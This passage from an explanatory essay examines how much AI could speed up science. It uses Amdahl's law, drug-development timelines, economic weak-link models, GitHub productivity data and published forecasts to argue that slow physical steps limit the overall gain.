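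These examples are still few. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review article that has not yet been peer-reviewed, calls the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

### A comparison that would separate robots from AI

The trial of experiment planners proposed earlier would hold the equipment constant. To measure the gain from a whole laboratory, researchers would also have to vary the equipment, with people and AI each planning work for both robots and human technicians. Suppose the four combinations took these times to reach the same goal:

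| | Technicians | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| People plan | 24 months | 8 months |
| AI plans | 20 months | 5 months |

In this invented example, an AI-run robotic laboratory is 4.8 times as fast as people working by hand. Robots alone make the work three times as fast. AI multiplies the speed by 1.6 if the laboratory already has robots, but by only 1.2 if it doesn't. A company that compared only the slowest and fastest combinations could credit AI with the whole 4.8-fold speedup.

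Each team should start with the same lysate, DNA and published recipe, and the organisers should record the total elapsed time, including repairs, deliveries and waits for a free machine. They should separately report the time needed to build the robots, because a laboratory can spread it over many projects. Some teams should use an ordinary optimisation program instead of a language model, so that the organisers can measure what the language model adds.

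Cloud laboratories make a smaller version of the trial affordable. Ginkgo now accepts outside experiments from $39 a run, so three planners (people, a language model and an optimisation program) could all send work to the same robots. With ten proteins and 300 runs per planner per protein, the trial would take 9,000 runs and cost at least $351,000. If the time needed typically varied about twofold from protein to protein, a trial of this size could detect a threefold advantage but not a 1.5-fold one.

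The organisers should then give each planner ten more proteins and have it predict, before any test, how much of each protein various mixtures will make. A planner that had learned why some mixtures work better than others should predict well and would need fewer experiments for the next protein, whereas one that had only found good recipes for the original ten would predict poorly.

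## How far faster steps add up to faster science

In the invented comparison of laboratories, AI planning helped more with robots than with technicians because planning took up a larger share of the time. Duraisamy's formula for such effects is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the parts of a program that have to run one step at a time. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

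overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The shopping trip in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* takes three hours, two of them on horseback to and from the shop. A car is ten times as fast as the horse, so p is 2/3, s is 10, and the speed-up is

1 / (1/3 + (2/3)/10) = 2.5

The trip now takes 72 minutes, including 60 spent choosing groceries. Even instant travel would save only the other 12 minutes, making the trip three times as fast as it was originally.

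The shopper would gain more by changing how the shopping is done. Two people who split the list could finish it in half an hour, so the trip would take 42 minutes and be 4.3 times as fast as on horseback. A shopper who ordered ahead and spent five minutes collecting the bags would need 17 minutes, which is more than ten times as fast as on horseback. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly suggest changes of this kind for spending less time on experiments.

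### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Laboratories can share out independent experiments and run them at the same time, but an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it. Suppose a project needs 60 experiments of a week each, and the longest chain in which each experiment depends on the one before has 12. One laboratory running them one at a time would take 60 weeks. Five laboratories could finish in 12 weeks at best, and 50 couldn't finish any sooner.

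A planner with spare laboratories can shorten the chain by guessing. It predicts the result of the first experiment and immediately starts the second on that assumption, then the third, and so on. When a prediction turns out wrong, the planner discards everything that depended on it. If each prediction is right with probability q, the planner completes on average up to

1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

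useful rounds in the time of one. With predictions that are right 90 percent of the time, that is ten rounds. A better reasoner predicts more results correctly, so this is one way in which thinking can replace waiting even when every experiment still has to take place.

But the results of the most informative experiments are often the hardest to predict. When the chemist in the earlier example halved the temperature range with each test, each result was equally likely to go either way, so guessing would complete only two rounds in the time of one. The chemist could instead run the tests for every possible result at once, but combining ten rounds into one this way takes 1,023 tests. And guessing doesn't help when an experiment needs the physical product of the one before, as when a biologist has to breed mice for several generations.

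The table shows how many rounds fit into ten years if each has to wait for the last. The times are typical or rounded.

| Experiment | Time per round | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test of a small program | 1 minute | About 5 million |
| Making a protein in a cell-free mixture | 1 day | About 3,650 |
| Growing a yeast strain | 5 days | 730 |
| Breeding one generation of mice | 10 weeks | About 50 |
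| Following mice until they die of old age | 3 years | 3 |
| Counting fractures in an osteoporosis trial | 3 to 5 years | 2 or 3 |
| Following people from birth to death | About 80 years | None |

If AI could plan experiments instantly, a programmer who now takes an hour to decide on a change and a minute to test it would work 61 times as fast, while a biologist who takes a week to plan a three-year study of mice would finish less than 1 percent sooner. Some computer experiments are slow too, since training a large AI model can take months.

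Researchers on ageing have found ways to shorten each round of experiments. In 2009, three American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice that first received it at 600 days old. A laboratory that starts with old mice waits roughly half as long for an answer, and it can raise the next group while the current study runs. Researchers also hope to measure a treatment's effect within months by using "epigenetic clocks", which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. They would first have to run some full-length studies to show that treatments that slow the clocks also lengthen life.

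### What instant discovery would do for a drug

In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical times for each stage of developing a drug. Their count starts once scientists have chosen a target, usually a protein for the drug to act on.

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Finding a compound that acts on the target and improving it | 4.5 |
| Safety tests in animals and cells | 1 |
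| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 trial, in a limited number of patients | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 trial, in many patients | 2.5 |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 |

If AI reduced the first stage to no time, the drug would still take nine years, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Removing the animal and cell tests as well would raise the speed-up to 1.7 times. For a tenfold speed-up, all the stages together would have to take 16 months, less than Phase 1 alone usually takes.

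Rentosertib is one of the first drugs that AI helped to design from the start. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company's software helped to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Insilico says the project took 18 months to produce a candidate drug, in February 2021. The first volunteer took the drug in November 2021, a Phase 2 trial began treating patients in mid-2023, and the company announced the results in November 2024.

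These dates cover about 63 months. If discovery had taken the usual four and a half years, the results would have come three years later. If it had taken no time, they would have come after 45 months, only 1.4 times as fast as they did. Insilico has therefore already saved most of the time that faster discovery can save. If Phase 3 and regulatory review take another four years, instant discovery would make the whole programme only 1.2 times as fast.

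The Phase 2 trial treated 71 patients for 12 weeks each. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so only a larger trial can confirm the effect. Each patient's treatment took only 12 weeks of the roughly 17 months between the first patient and the results. Much of the remaining time was spent finding patients and completing the follow-up and analysis, and better organisation could shorten some of this work.

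A Phase 2 trial is often the first real test of whether a theory of a disease holds in people. By Paul and colleagues' figures, the result comes four years after the first human dose. A company that tested three theories one after another would need 12 years to learn that all three were wrong. An AI that predicted human responses well enough to reject two of them in advance would save eight years, far more than it could save by designing each drug faster.

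AI could also increase the number of drugs without shortening the wait for any of them. Paul and colleagues' figures imply that about 12 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach patients. Doubling that share would produce twice as many new drugs from the same trials, but each would still take as long as before, as Teslo pointed out about osteoporosis.

### Money can loosen a bottleneck

Amdahl's law ignores what a laboratory does with the money it saves. The economist Benjamin Jones models this spending in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks, all of them necessary. People do some of the tasks and machines do the rest, and the laboratory divides a fixed budget among them to make progress as fast as possible.

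Suppose AI takes over tasks that used a third of the time and a third of the budget, and does them instantly at no cost. Without those tasks the project is 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory can then spend the freed money on the remaining tasks, which makes them 1.5 times as fast too. Together the two effects give 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. In general, for the case Benjamin Jones uses most,

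maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of spending on tasks AI does not do)²

About two thirds of research spending in the United States goes on people and one third on equipment, buildings and materials. The table applies the formula to that split. The first four rows are his examples.

| What AI does instantly and at no cost | Share of spending left | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-human tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
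| All of the non-human tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All of the non-human tasks and a quarter of the human ones | 1/2 | 4 |
| All of the non-human tasks and 90 percent of the human ones | 1/15 | 225 |
| Half of the non-human tasks and 90 percent of the human ones | 7/30 | 18 |

The last two rows differ only because of microscopes, particle accelerators, buildings and other things that software can't replace. Benjamin Jones warns that the need for such equipment would make the largest speed-ups even harder to achieve.

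In his main case, even unlimited intelligence can't speed up progress tenfold unless AI can do about half of the tasks that people now do. If AI takes over a larger share, the machines don't have to be as productive. At 80 percent of the human tasks, a tenfold rise in their productivity is enough to speed up progress about tenfold. He concludes that Amodei's millions of fast AI researchers would not achieve a tenfold speed-up in a field where more than half of the human work has to happen outside a computer.

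The squared term applies only if more money can speed up the remaining tasks. A laboratory can buy a second microscope, but spending more won't make mice age faster. If money made no difference to the remaining tasks, each maximum would fall to its square root, from 225 to 15 and from 18 to about 4.

One piece of evidence for his choice of formula is a 2019 study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how strongly the weakest contributor limits a team's research in hundreds of fields. The estimate for the typical field was close to the case above. The study covered only teams of people, so its results may not apply to teams of people and AI. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better.

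### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has studied the same problem in the economy as a whole. He calls tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that computers do mathematics at enormous speed while people still decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

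Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They assume that more of one kind of work is a poor replacement for another. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when no replacement is possible. Benjamin Jones's main case corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If AI did all the mental work that now earns a third of national income, with unlimited productivity, output would rise by 18 percent in their model. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would rise by 50 percent, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for future AI.

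Their full model also lets AI speed up the production of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. They ran it for two scenarios. In the first, machines improve at the rate they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with steady growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, incomes then become infinite before 2060 and the model breaks down.

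These figures are preliminary, and one of the main inputs is shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks machines took over in each period, a step they call "heroic". Growth in output is also a poor measure of scientific progress, because a discovery can take decades to affect the economy.

By one estimate, at least 87 percent of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did but had taken over no new ones. If science works similarly, AI that learns to handle samples or recruit patients would speed up science more than AI that gets better at analysing data.

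### When AI improves a search

Much of science is searching through possibilities, where a better guess can remove slow work that researchers would otherwise have to wait for. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test and testing it. They multiply the productivity of these four stages to get the productivity of research as a whole.

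If one in 1,000 candidate molecules binds to a protein and a laboratory can test ten a day, it will take about 100 days on average to find one that binds. If one in ten of the candidates AI proposes binds, the laboratory needs about one day. In the model, this hundredfold improvement in design makes discovery a hundred times as productive. No other stage limits the gain, but design cannot improve further once every candidate works.

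This result holds only if the other stages take little time. If the 100-day search were part of a 1,000-day project, shortening it to one day would make the project just 1.1 times as fast. Each test in the model is also assumed to be quick and final. A binding test in a dish can be both, but it doesn't show whether the molecule helps a patient.

Agrawal and colleagues also limit how many combinations of ideas scientists in their model can search. Thirty existing ideas can form more than a billion combinations, and each new idea doubles the number, but they assume that the number scientists can effectively search grows only in proportion to the number of ideas. They make assumptions like this partly to keep growth in the model from exploding, so the model isn't evidence that AI won't cause an explosion. They also assume that people will remain better than AI at some kinds of scientific judgement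 for about ten years.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is credited with three conditions for where AI should help most: too many possibilities to check one by one, a clear measure of success, and enough data or a good simulator. Predicting protein shapes met all three. Research on human ageing has plenty of possible treatments, but reliably measuring whether one works takes decades.

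### What happened when programmers got faster

Software is a useful case for checking these models, because AI has advanced furthest there and most tests run quickly. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

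Developers using the newest AI tools, including agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, the sets of changes that programmers record together, rose by 180 percent. Developers worked on 50 percent more projects, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent. Under Amdahl's law, output would rise by about 30 percent if AI made about a quarter of the work 17 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. The comparison is rough because 17 times as much code isn't necessarily 17 times as much progress.

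Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the need for people to review the code and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, close to the value Jones and Tonetti assume. But developers may also have had no reason to release more often. More new programs appeared in app stores, but people did not use new apps more than before in any of the four stores studied. Better AI may remove the delay caused by human review, but a shortage of interested users would remain.

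The comparison isn't randomised, and developers may take up AI just when they are about to do more work. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching developers on their recent activity. They also cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent less productive. That trial used older tools, but it shows that a developer can get more code from AI without finishing sooner.

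### More papers on fewer topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and found about 311,000. Most of these relied on earlier kinds of machine learning, such as programs that classify images, so the results provide little evidence about recent AI agents.

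Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.4 years earlier. The reason may be that productive scientists were more likely to take up AI. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

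To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point, with similar papers close together, and measured how far a batch of papers spread from its centre. Batches of AI papers spread 4.6 percent less than batches of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI study also cited one another 22 percent less often, which suggests that their authors were working in parallel without developing one another's ideas.

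Hao and colleagues conclude that AI narrows science, but their measurement mainly shows that AI papers cluster together. AI papers made up less than 1 percent of the total, and science as a whole would cover less ground only if scientists gave up other topics to write them. As mentioned earlier, scientists who use language models cite more varied work than others, so newer tools may not have the same effect.

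The clustering matters for scientific generalisation mainly because of its likely cause, the availability of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers concentrate in areas with plentiful data, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. AI has so far sped up analysis where someone had already done the slow work of measurement. The researchers recommend developing AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data, which would speed up measurement too.

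### Forecasts and what they assume

Forecasters often disagree about how much AI will speed up science because they make different assumptions about which tasks it will take over. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked hundreds of machine-learning researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress worldwide would become about ten times as fast within two years of machines reaching that level, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. Under that assumption, no step would have to wait for people, so only physical limits and the time needed to put the machines to work would hold back progress.

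AI developers tend to expect larger speed-ups, and to expect them sooner. In October 2024, Amodei forecast a tenfold speed-up in biology, assuming that powerful AI can run experiments and invent faster ways to do them. Agrawal and colleagues quote Hassabis as saying in 2025 that AI might cut the time to design a drug from an average of ten years to months or even weeks. If he means design alone, Paul and colleagues' figures suggest that drugs would reach patients about 1.5 times as fast. If he means the whole ten years, trials included, he is also assuming that most of the trials will disappear.

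In the same year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that by 2035 anyone should be able to use as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. In Benjamin Jones's model, however, even an unlimited supply of intelligence could change a field only a little if most of its tasks need something else. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that such forecasts help AI companies raise money.

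The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.55 percent in total over ten years. He left out any large change to the process of science because he thought one unlikely in that time. Since he assumed that science would stay slow, his estimate is not evidence that it will.

Jones and Tonetti's work has drawn the opposite criticism, that its growth estimates are too low. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicted growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest Jones and Tonetti scenario that the post discusses. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones does and doubts that weak links will slow growth as much.

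People could check these assumptions years before the forecasts fall due by recording how long each step takes in real projects. For drugs, they could publish when a company chose its target, found a candidate, treated the first volunteer and finished each trial. If Amodei is right, the times between the later dates should start to shrink soon after AI becomes powerful enough. If only the time before the first volunteer shrinks, drug development cannot become twice as fast.
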